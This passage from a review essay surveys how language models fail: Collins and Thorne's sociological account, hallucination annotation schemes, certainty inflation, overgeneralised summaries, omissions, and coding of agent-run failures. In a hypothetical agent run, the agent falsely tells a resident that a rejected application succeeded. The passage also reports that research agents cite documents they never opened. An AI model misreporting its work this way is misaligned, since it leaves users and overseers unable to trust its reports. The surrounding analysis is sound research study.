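Collins lists eight reasons, seven of which came from the physicists. For instance, they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the author had accomplished little. The paper and its journal repeatedly cited the same group of people, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a genre long outdated. Collins himself added the eighth reason, which is that the physicists' training had already taught them where to direct their attention. He and Thorne conclude that such judgements depend on conversation within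 small groups of experts, which models cannot join.

The study shows how physicists judge a paper, but Collins and Thorne did not give the paper to a model, so it doesn't show that a model would judge differently. Several of the physicists' reasons for dismissing it, such as an obscure journal or a circular pattern of citations, can also be found in written text. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to arrive at similar criteria, but they object that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists remember that they might be "missing an unknown Einstein". On this paper, though, the filter and the physicists would have agreed. A better test would use papers with strange claims that experts did take seriously, such as Joe Weber's claim that his gravitational-wave detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

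### Goats after the apocalypse

Models did take part in the second study, which uses the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door B. The contestant should switch, because the car is behind A with probability 1/3 and behind B with probability 2/3.

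In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended swapping, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions answered correctly, but Collins and Thorne think that the models had not learned to reason better. Presumably, either online discussion of the glass doors had entered the training data or developers had inserted the answer by hand.

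To test this idea, Collins and Thorne needed a version of the puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played the game. All 20 advised swapping to get the car. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. Fourteen people replied. Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no explanation and two who disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat.

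The rejected replies cannot account for the difference, because even if all four of those people had overlooked the goat's new value, ten out of 14 people noticed it and none of the 20 models did. The wording might account for some of it, since anyone who hears a puzzle explained and then hears it again with one change will suspect that the change matters, and the models received only the new version. It is also debatable whether the models were wrong. Collins and Thorne judge the answers against an aim that most people would guess but that the prompt does not state. A contestant who wants a goat should keep door A, which hides one with probability 2/3, or ask for the goat already on view.

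### When familiar text takes over

Failures can come from too much text about a question as well as too little. Too much can cause overshadowing, in which a familiar pattern overrides the details of a case. Collins and Thorne describe a prompt in which someone puts a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope and asks for the probability that the cat is alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as in the many discussions of Schrödinger's cat, but in those the cat starts out alive.

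Larger experiments have confirmed the effect. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. They gave both versions to nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

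| | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that had memorised a riddle more closely did better on the original and worse on the altered version, as overshadowing predicts. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

These percentages do not show how often overshadowing occurs in ordinary use. The puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for example, had instructions to check that large models still got the altered version wrong.

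Overshadowing also complicates the claim that information sources are the main cause. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data containing two sets of statements, one more common than the other, that shared most of their wording but had different endings. The models sometimes gave the common set's ending to statements from the rarer set, and the rate of this error rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' frequencies. Zhang and colleagues report that such errors persist even when every training statement is true. So the mix of text matters as well as its accuracy, which fits the sociological account. But larger models made these errors more often than smaller ones trained on the same data, and the source of information cannot explain that difference.

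### Will the models catch up?

Collins and Thorne expect models to answer the apocalypse question differently within a year or two, because their own article will put the answer into the written record. They maintain that this will not make models any cleverer, and that models will still fail on the next new question. But anyone who thinks models are learning to reason better also expects them to solve the apocalypse question, so a correct answer would not show which view is right. Questions that nobody has yet discussed would be a better test. If models only absorb written answers, their failure rate on such questions should stay about the same from one generation to the next.

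The evidence on fresh puzzles is mixed. After ChatGPT had learned to solve the version with glass doors, Collins tried one with opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, although probably no one had written about this version, and Collins and Thorne say they don't know how it did so. In the riddle experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops between original and altered riddles, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. That looks like progress, but Claude Opus 4.6, another recent model, also had one of the largest drops. Altered riddles had become a popular way to test models by then, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned from other examples.

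In another test, recounted in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), someone asked four AI systems whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. A post about the result drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. *The Model Says Walk* (March 2026) reports that six of seven openly available models still preferred walking in every phrasing of the question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all of them. OpenAI had released it in August 2025, months before the discussion, so it preferred the correct answer without having been trained on that discussion.

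*BrainBench* (2026) attributes such failures to models not using knowledge they have. Models know that a car has to be at the car wash, but the short distance prompts them to give the usual advice to walk. If that is right, training on more text about car washes would hide the weakness without removing it, much as Collins and Thorne argue. However, the weakness would lie in how the model uses its knowledge, not in where that knowledge came from.

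Search and abstention challenge the account less than they seem to. The 20 models that took the apocalypse test included search-based systems such as Perplexity, which gave the same answer as the rest. A search tool gives a model newer text, but it is still written text. Collins had already conceded that a program could check book titles against a list, but argued that the model could still invent things that are harder to check.

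Some models decline to answer, so the response imperative is not a fixed property of language models. Collins could call this retrospective socialisation too, since people train models to decline. But to decline in the right cases, a model has to judge what it knows, which the classification calls reflexivity. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested a related skill by asking eight models, all now more than a year old, to reflect on their first attempts at an open-ended task and try again. Average pass rates rose from 13–28 per cent to 31–52 per cent, but no method of reflection stopped the models from repeating their mistakes.

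New mathematics is a greater challenge to the argument. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that nobody had proved before, whereas Collins and Thorne write that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of question that the written record does not discuss. GPT-6 Astra's answers to the unpublished physics problems described earlier are also evidence against this claim.

The account allows for exceptions in what Collins and Thorne call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. Mathematics arguably qualifies too, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof even when they disagree about which questions are worth asking. But critics would need to name the hypernormal fields in advance, because if they apply the label only after a machine has succeeded in a field,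 no success could count against the theory.

Collins is not troubled that newer models may make his examples outdated. When a referee objected that newer models no longer invented his publications, Collins asked what mechanism had fixed the problem. He compares his position to that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus's arguments still helped to show how differently from people the winning machines played.

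### One cause and thirteen examples

If all failures had the same cause, and one could list every way it operates, the list would be complete. The classification names only a "main" cause, which leaves room for others. Six of its 13 kinds are technical mistakes, and it is hard to see why a child's upbringing would prevent all of them. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, suggests that some failures come from missing cognitive tools, and mentions that models were once bad at arithmetic with large numbers.

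Wallis also offers a different explanation, that a model recommends putting glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue. Collins would probably disagree, because he holds that thorough immersion in a group's language can replace practical experience. On his view, a model that had learned language among people who talk about food would not make this recommendation, even if it had never eaten anything.

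Some of the failures also have rival explanations that do not involve socialisation. Guo and Li's theorem, for example, attributes confident falsehoods to limited memory, and a model with that limitation would behave much as the response imperative describes.

The three groups are also defined by different things (a missing ability, a setting and a type of error), so a single failure could belong to more than one. ChatGPT's invented book might be a failure of reflexivity, because the model did not assess its knowledge of Collins, or a failure of interaction, because its answer served mainly to satisfy a question. The software testers James Bach and Michael Bolton, who published their own list of model "syndromes" on DevelopSense, acknowledge that their categories may overlap.

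One example per kind also cannot establish that the list is exhaustive, because each example proves only that its own category is not empty. Comparing models with people may hide some kinds of failure. It draws attention to things that people do well and models do badly, so a weakness that both share is easy to miss.

Inviting readers to send additions amounts to treating the list's completeness as a conjecture, which a single failure outside all 13 kinds would refute. But readers will send such failures only if they notice them and know about the list. A more demanding test would take failures collected for another purpose and count how many fit the list.

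## Annotated texts: the kinds of information failure found in outputs

Checking a list of failures against examples gathered for another purpose requires outputs in which someone has already marked the errors. Researchers who build hallucination detectors produce such collections, some with tens of thousands of entries. How well a collection can test a list depends on where the outputs came from and what the annotators were told to mark.

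### Spans and claims

In an annotation study, researchers sample outputs, divide each output into units, compare the units with a standard, and assign a category to each unit that fails. In early studies the unit was often the whole response, which annotators marked as hallucinated or not. In newer work, such as *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set that covers several tasks, annotators mark the spans, or particular words, that are wrong, so that an editor knows what to correct.

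In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators see an image, a question about it and a model's answer. They highlight every part of the answer that the image does not support and give each part exactly one of five labels. If they find nothing to highlight, they write "No hallucination" in a comment box.

Marking spans of text works well for an error such as the 81 in the water summary, but less well when a model reverses a whole conclusion. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) examined 40 real medical hallucinations, most of them reversals. One answer about knee implants swapped the component that affects alignment with the one that does not, so no single word was the mistake. Three language models largely agreed on which spans to mark, but only one of 18 passed a human check.

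Researchers can instead split the output into claims. The water summary makes about seven: the utility tested 240 homes, the tests took place in March, 81 homes exceeded the limit, old pipes are the cause, the utility serves about 50,000 people, it will replace the pipes, and the work is free. The notice supports four of these, so three of the seven (43 per cent) fail.

The comparison can also start from the notice, which states about seven facts. Four are unchanged in the summary, two are altered (the 18 and the "probably"), and the deadline is missing. Checking the notice's facts against the summary reveals the missing deadline but not the 50,000 people, since the notice never mentions them. Hallucination detectors usually start from the output, which reveals the 50,000 people but not the missing deadline.

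### Eleven categories

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has one of the more detailed lists. The top level divides failures into those of faithfulness and those of factuality, the middle level has five groups, and the bottom level has 11 categories. The first three groups in the table belong to faithfulness and the last two to factuality. The examples are from the paper, and most are shortened.

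| Group | Category | What the output does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | Performs a different task | The user wants the sum of a list of numbers; the model removes duplicates |
| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | Breaks a requirement such as format, length or tone | The user wants a high-level category for a statement; the model gives "Market Trends/Stock Market Performance" |
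| Input | Contradiction with input content | Conflicts with the input | The user asks about "Imposter Syndrome"; the model describes "Imposters Syndrome" |
| Input | Baseless information | Adds unsupported material to a task that forbids it | The user wants a sentence about a barking dog corrected; the model adds a squirrel |
| Input | Information omission | Drops details that the task requires | In the same sentence, the dog no longer barks at its foe |
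| Internal | Contradiction within output content | Conflicts with itself | A recipe for a White Grapefruit Mule ends by calling it a Red Grapefruit Mule |
| Internal | Structural incoherence | Repeats itself or falls apart | A recipe lists the same quarter cup of milk twice |
| Fact contradiction | Factual recall error | Gets a single fact wrong | The model places the footballer Lionel Messi at Barcelona "now" |
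| Fact contradiction | Factual inference error | Combines or interprets facts wrongly | The model explains a feature of old cartoons by computer colouring |
| Fact fabrication | Fabricated entity | Invents a thing | An underwater "Sapphire Lattice" makes tropical seas turquoise |
| Fact fabrication | Fictional attribution | Invents information about a real person or thing | Tsar Nicholas II secretly negotiated a new monarchy with the British |

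The annotation criteria clearly separate some similar categories. A claim counts as a contradiction only if the input is enough to refute it, and as baseless information only if it does not conflict with the input. In the water summary, the figure of 81 is therefore a contradiction, and the figure of 50,000 people is baseless information.

Other boundaries are less clear. Xu and colleagues define a recall error by its cause, the model's inability to retrieve relevant knowledge. But under their criteria, a recall error involves one fact and an inference error involves several. Annotators who count facts still can't see whether the model remembered badly or reasoned badly. The paper's example of a contradiction is also odd, since the model's only visible mistake is one extra letter.

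An omission leaves nothing in the output to highlight, so Xu and colleagues mark the missing words in the input. In one case, a user wants the sentence "Sophie was exhausted after a long day at school" rewritten from another character's point of view, and the model writes "Tom found Sophie exhausted". The detector they trained marks "after a long day at school" as an omission, although Tom may not know what kind of day she had.

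Xu and colleagues call their list comprehensive. As evidence, they match each category to a term from earlier research, such as "undertranslation" for omission. This shows that every category has a precedent, but to show that the list has no gaps, they would have needed to find a category for every failure that earlier researchers had described.

The data of Xu and colleagues cannot show whether their 11 types are complete. GPT-4o produced the errors by altering correct outputs, one span at a time, to match a category that the researchers had chosen in advance. For the test set, two annotators then checked whether each error fitted its definition. About a third of the items failed, and the researchers repaired most of these and dropped the rest, which left 1,124 faulty outputs. Because every error was made to fit an existing category, the set could not reveal a twelfth. The detector could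 not reveal one either, since it must choose one of the 11 types or "no hallucination".

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that artificial errors do not capture the variety of natural ones, and that real outputs often contain several errors at once. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, 396 answers contain more than one error.

That collection also divides factual errors by subject, such as dates, numbers, places, roles and causes. Xu and colleagues would group many of these together as recall errors. The collection also has a category for details more specific than the evidence allows, which has no direct counterpart among the 11. Finer divisions can make it harder for annotators to agree. *HalluScope* (2026) uses 12 types for models that handle images as well as text, and its annotators typically agreed that a span was wrong but sometimes disagreed about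 the type.

### Outdated answers and lost qualifiers

The Messi example shows that the 11 categories do not separate outdated answers from other errors. A model whose training data ended before Messi left Barcelona in 2021 would correctly recall that he played there. That answer became wrong when he changed clubs, so better recall would not correct it. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination.

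Researchers who care about outdated information test for it separately. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They drew the questions from the same day's BBC News reporting, so a model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

The list also has no category for misplaced confidence. The water summary left out "probably", and the closest category for that error is "information omission", which also covers the omitted deadline. But omitting the deadline leaves readers uninformed, while omitting "probably" makes them too sure.

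Some newer protocols do cover certainty. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, has an error category called "False Certainty" for answers that present an uncertain outcome as definite. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives the judge of a summary six questions about certainty, including whether the summary drops words such as "may" and whether it states speculation as fact.

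In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models rewrite single sentences. They treat expressed certainty as separate from factuality, since a sentence can become more confident whether or not it is true. In one case, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

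Five models produced new versions of 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model compared each original with its new version, without labels showing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 30 to 49 per cent of outputs, depending on the model, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When asked to rewrite a finding for *The New York Times*, two of the models changed its certainty about 75 per cent of the time.

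The changes can also accumulate. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40 per cent after five in a row. People who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the judge model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

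A summary can also omit the words that limit a finding's scope. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a finance report in which use of a digital tool rose 12 per cent among retail clients in one region during one quarter. A summariser might drop these limits and report a 12 per cent rise for everyone.

The largest study of this failure in research summaries is by Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, which *Royal Society Open Science* published in 2025. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it took at least one of three forms:

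- a generic statement about a whole class, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no quantity or particular group of people;
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have confined it to the people studied;
- a recommendation to act.

In one of their examples, researchers found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

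Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, first after a simple request and then after a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

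Asking for accuracy worsened the results for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's readers. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

These counts depend heavily on grammar. One original abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. A summary that changed this to "does not significantly increase" counted as broader, though many readers would see little difference. The method also records only whether a text contains any generalised conclusion. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained one, so a summary that broadened another of their claims would not have added to the count. Peters and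 Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard, so they did not assess whether its own conclusions were justified.

Newer models have replaced all ten. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied a related failure in seven more recent systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. They describe three patterns:

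- Unsupported composition: three techniques each make a model cheaper to run in some settings, and the report concludes that all three together will keep it fast, which no source tested.
- Scope expansion: an advantage from particular comparisons becomes a general fact.
- Premature closure: a method that reduces a problem "fundamentally resolves" it.

To detect smoothing, one AI agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and a second searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A third model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more ranged from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research, with Claude Opus 5.5 at just over half. These shares may be too high, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 per cent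 of the conclusions that the third model had scored that high.

The systems seem to fail partly because they don't read most of the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of its cited documents, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had much less effect. Telling a model to be careful can therefore help, although the results from 2025 might suggest otherwise, and it works best when the model also has the full documents.

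A checker that examines citations one at a time can easily miss smoothing. Each source cited for a claim may support it, but the claim can still be too strong because the report left out the conditions.

### Errors in nine tasks and their origins

Xu and colleagues made their errors to order, so their collection cannot show which kinds are common. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts. The prompts cover nine tasks:

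- writing code that imports software packages;
- finding references for a scientific claim, often a false one;
- summarising news articles;
- simplifying texts;
- writing biographies;
- describing meetings between historical figures who could not have met;
- listing more items than exist;
- justifying a yes-or-no answer;
- justifying a numerical answer.

For each task, an automatic checker splits the response into units and compares each one with a source. It looks up package names in the official Python index and paper titles in a research database. For summaries, GPT-3.5 lists the separate claims and checks whether the article supports them.

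The error rate depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4, 3 per cent of the claims in its summaries were unsupported, compared with 13 per cent in biographies and 86 per cent where it had to justify a yes-or-no answer. When people rechecked 100 summary claims, they disagreed with the checker on 9. That is a higher rate than GPT-4's measured error rate on summaries, so small differences between good summarisers probably mean little.

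Ravichander and colleagues then examined by hand 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the stronger models. Of these, 83 were intrinsic in Maynez and colleagues' sense, meaning that the model had misrepresented something in the article. The other 17 introduced outside facts, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. Wrong names and verbs were common, and grammatical errors were rare.

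The 83 per cent figure comes from news summaries by models that newer ones have since replaced. The proportions differed even between similar tasks. When the same models simplified texts, 49 per cent of the unsupported statements contained new information. A classification based on summaries alone would give a poor idea of how often models invent things.

Ravichander and colleagues also sort errors by their likely origin in the training data:

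- Type A: the data contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the data contained the incorrect fact, or the fact in a context that changed its meaning.
- Type C: the data contained neither.

These types cover nearly every case as a matter of logic. The correct fact is either in the training data or not, and the same is true of the incorrect one, which gives four combinations. Three of them are types A, B and C. The fourth, where both facts are present, counts as both A and B, so the types can overlap. They apply only when a model answers from what it learned in training. For summaries and other tasks that supply a text, Ravichander and colleagues add conclusions that the text doesn't support as a fourth source of error.

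The most common type varied with the task. Of 29 package names that Llama-3-70B invented, 21 were type B because they appeared in a large collection of web text, in some cases as the name of a file in someone's project. When models gave a US senator the wrong university, the error was often type A because the correct university was in the data. Invented meetings between historical figures were rarely type B, because the two names seldom appeared in the same document.

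Only OLMo's developers had disclosed the training data for their model in the package study, so for the other models Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that might resemble the training data. A search for matching words can also miss a fact that the data only implies. Researchers can therefore be sure that the four combinations cover every case but unsure which one a given error belongs to. *HART* (2026) keeps such questions apart by labelling each faulty fragment separately for its type, the mechanism behind it and its source.

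A checker's design limits which failures it finds. *HiSciBench* (2025) reports that 81 per cent of the unverifiable references in literature reviews by general-purpose models were fabrications. A title search catches these but misses real papers cited for claims they do not contain, a kind of false attribution that Ravichander and colleagues leave to future work. They also state that their measures do not show whether a response contains all the information it should.

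### What summaries leave out

To count omissions, researchers need a list of what a summary should contain. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, took theirs from 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 articles on computer graphics in which people had already labelled the sentences that make the argument. In the legal opinions, these sentences state the question before the court, the ruling or the reasons for it.

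GPT-4o broke the important sentences into single facts. A judge model then compared each fact with the summary and labeled it as covered, omitted or misstated. A sentence's coverage is the share of its facts that the summary gets right, and the summary's score is the average coverage of all the important sentences.

Elaraby and Litman tested eight openly available models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In summaries of the full set of legal opinions, the models left out 28 to 47 per cent of the facts, depending on the model, and misstated 3 to 6 per cent. In summaries of the articles, they left out 34 to 50 per cent and misstated about 1 per cent or less.

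Compared with the scores of human summaries, these figures mean different things in each field. On the legal opinions, human summaries scored 0.98 out of 1 and the best model 0.73, so the models were leaving out things that experts kept. On the articles, human summaries scored 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the judge, and the best model scored about 0.80. Much of what counts as missing there is material that human authors also chose to leave out.

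Omissions from the legal summaries followed a pattern. Models drew mostly on the beginning and end of a document, and they covered rulings better than the reasons for them, so a reader would often learn who won without learning why.

A follow-up study, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026), found that the newer GPT-5-mini scored only slightly higher, at 0.74, on the same legal opinions. Four small Qwen3 models left out 30 to 56 per cent of the facts and misstated 10 to 12 per cent. Training the small models on a larger model's summaries cut the smallest model's omissions from 56 to 31 per cent, but its misstatements rose from 10 to 12 per cent, perhaps because a summary that includes more facts has more chances to get one wrong. Both kinds of error fell in the largest of the four.

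If a team measured only false statements, training would seem to have made the smallest model worse. By coverage, it improved a great deal.

### What annotators have instructions to find

Annotators find the kinds of failure that their instructions describe. Many instructions describe only false or unsupported statements, and some explicitly exclude omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints an organisation's instructions to the AI judge it was using to check AI-written notes of medical consultations. Under those instructions, information missing from the note was not an error and the judge was not to flag it, so a judge that followed them would report no omissions, however many the notes contained.

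Such choices can affect which failure appears most common. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, and unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 3. But *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI-written summaries of patient records now find omissions to be the most common failure. These evaluations covered different kinds of documents, and the evaluators also asked different questions.

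Lin and colleagues built a detector specifically for omissions. It learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, and estimates which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would have included. It then flags any important sentence that the AI summary does not cover. This costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary. No expert has to list the essential facts for each patient, but if clinicians routinely left something out of their summaries, the detector will probably treat it as unimportant too.

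## Coding agent runs by hand, and how far coders agree

An AI agent works in steps, such as opening a page, running a program or messaging another agent, so it leaves a longer record than a single summary does. Because each step depends on earlier ones, one mistake can lead to several more. Researchers who study these failures read the log of a run, called a trace or trajectory, and assign categories to what went wrong, which they call coding. They first have to decide which error in the run the category should describe.

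Suppose that on 1 June a Calder Bay resident asks an agent to apply for the free pipes. The log shows four errors:

- Step 2: the agent opens the website of another town's utility, notices the mistake and goes back.
- Step 5: it notes the deadline as 30 July instead of 30 June.
- Step 8: it schedules the application for 10 July.
- Step 11: the utility rejects the late application, and the agent tells the resident that it went through.

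A coder who labels only the first error will record the use of the wrong website, which did no harm. One who looks for the decisive error will probably choose step 5. One who labels every error will count four, although the error at step 8 is a consequence of step 5. The false report at step 11 did not cause the missed deadline, but it may have deprived the resident of the chance to ask for an exception, and a coder who labels only step 5 would leave it out.

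### The first error, the decisive one or all of them

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including online retail, cloud-service incidents and open-ended web research. Their coders marked every failure in a run, then identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent does not recover.

In one of these runs, a team of agents had to find and read a research paper. Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, attributes the failure to step 3, where the browsing agent could not open the documents. But the coordinating agent worked around this by giving the job to a file-handling agent. At step 33 that agent tried to read a file from a location that did not exist, and the team never recovered, so Barke and colleagues label step 33 as the failure.

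They also describe the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, which differs slightly from their definition. The Calder Bay agent did not recover from its note at step 5, though it could have on any day until 30 June. The error became unrecoverable when the deadline passed, and the agent took no step at that moment.

Labelling every error avoids this problem but makes the total depend on how coders count repetitions. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, the coders marked 295 failures, 22 of them in one run. Nine of those 22 entries record that the browsing agent did not get the information for the date it needed, and at least eight more record that the coordinator tried or planned to get it by email. A different team could reasonably have counted all of these entries as two failures.

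Researchers who code only failed runs also cannot tell which errors matter. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They had a language model look for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them.

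Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of successful debates and the same share of failed ones. The largest difference was in how often the group kept a mistaken view of the problem after someone had challenged it, which happened in 8 per cent of successful debates and 60 per cent of failed ones. Part of that gap is to be expected, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something. The equal rates for reasoning errors are more informative, because they suggest that finding a reasoning error in a failed run is not enough to explain why it failed. *MASIF* (2026) addresses the same problem by studying errors that did not decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs.

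The label can also depend on how an error affected the rest of the run. Pitre and colleagues describe answer drift, in which a group's answer changes from round to round. They class it as a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and as a recovery failure if it pulls the group away from a correct answer. Two coders could read the same messages and choose different categories because they disagree about the drift's effect.

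Most researchers treat such disagreement as noise and try to remove it, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps it, because experts may make different assumptions about the right way to do the task. Three experts mark the steps they think caused a failure, and the results distinguish steps that all three marked from steps that only some did. In the Calder Bay run, an expert who thinks an agent should always recheck a deadline before scheduling anything might blame step 8.

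### How MAST came about

These studies most often compare their own classifications with MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Cemri's team wanted to know why teams of AI agents often do little better than a single agent, and they derived their categories from traces of agent runs.

In the first stage, open coding, annotators read traces without a list of categories and wrote a short note whenever something went wrong. They compared the notes, merged those that described the same behaviour, and continued until new traces produced no new kinds of note. This gave them a draft list of categories with definitions.

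In the second stage, several annotators independently labelled the same traces to test whether different people would use the list in the same way. They then met to discuss each case where they differed. If a definition had caused the disagreement, they rewrote it, or they split, merged or dropped categories. They repeated the labelling and discussion with the revised list.

Six expert annotators took part, and the traces covered more than 200 tasks and seven agent frameworks. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

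- specification issues, such as repeating a step or not knowing when to stop;
- misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input;
- task verification, such as finishing too early or checking the result badly.

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions to a language model, checked its labels against human ones and used it to annotate traces automatically. Reading long traces by hand would have limited them to a much smaller collection. *MASIF* reports that the analysis eventually covered 1,642 traces.

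The figure of 0.88 measures agreement after the coders had negotiated. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) reports agreement both early and late in a similar process. In the pilot round, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of cases on the border between categories. Later, with rules for those cases, two people coded 150 failures from the software site GitHub and 80 from research papers, and their kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on what they were coding. Some of that improvement may come from seeing the failures more clearly and some from adopting a convention for the doubtful ones, but kappa doesn't separate the two.

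### Checklists and subclasses

Barke and colleagues assign the critical failure to exactly one of nine categories, and they tried to make the boundaries between categories clear by giving each one three or four yes-or-no questions. For an "invalid invocation", the coder asks whether the agent attempted a tool call, whether the tool reported a malformed request, and whether the cause was something else, such as a network fault or a login page. Several of the questions are there only to rule out a neighbouring category.

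The questions work well for errors that leave an explicit message in the log, but less well for errors of content. Suppose an agent opens the Calder Bay notice with a tool and reports 81 homes instead of 18. A coder would answer "yes" to every question under "invention of new information", because the agent relied on a figure that appears nowhere in the evidence. The coder would also answer "yes" to every question under "misinterpretation of tool output", because the figure contradicts what the tool returned. The coder would still have to choose between the two categories without help from the questions.

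The definition of "invention of new information" explicitly includes leaving out relevant information, but one of its questions is whether the claim is absent from all the evidence. An omitted deadline, for example, is present in the evidence, so a coder who followed the questions literally would not count its omission as invention.

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, drew much finer distinctions for accounting. They tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in invented companies. Accounting experts reviewed low-scoring runs, first checking that the model had made a mistake, and developed seven top-level categories. Six of these divide into 39 subclasses, and the seventh is "other valid failure".

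The two classifications divide the same failures differently. The following assignments apply the published definitions to the water summary and to two common problems in agent runs:

| Failure | Barke and colleagues | Benchek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 18 homes become 81 | Invention of new information, or misinterpretation of tool output | Communication (final output mistake), if the agent's own working had 18 |
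| "Probably" disappears | Invention of new information | Communication (overconfidence) |
| The deadline is missing | Invention of new information, by the definition | Information gathering if the agent never noticed it; communication if it did |
| A service the agent needs is down | System failure | No category for the outage itself; planning, if the agent does not retry |
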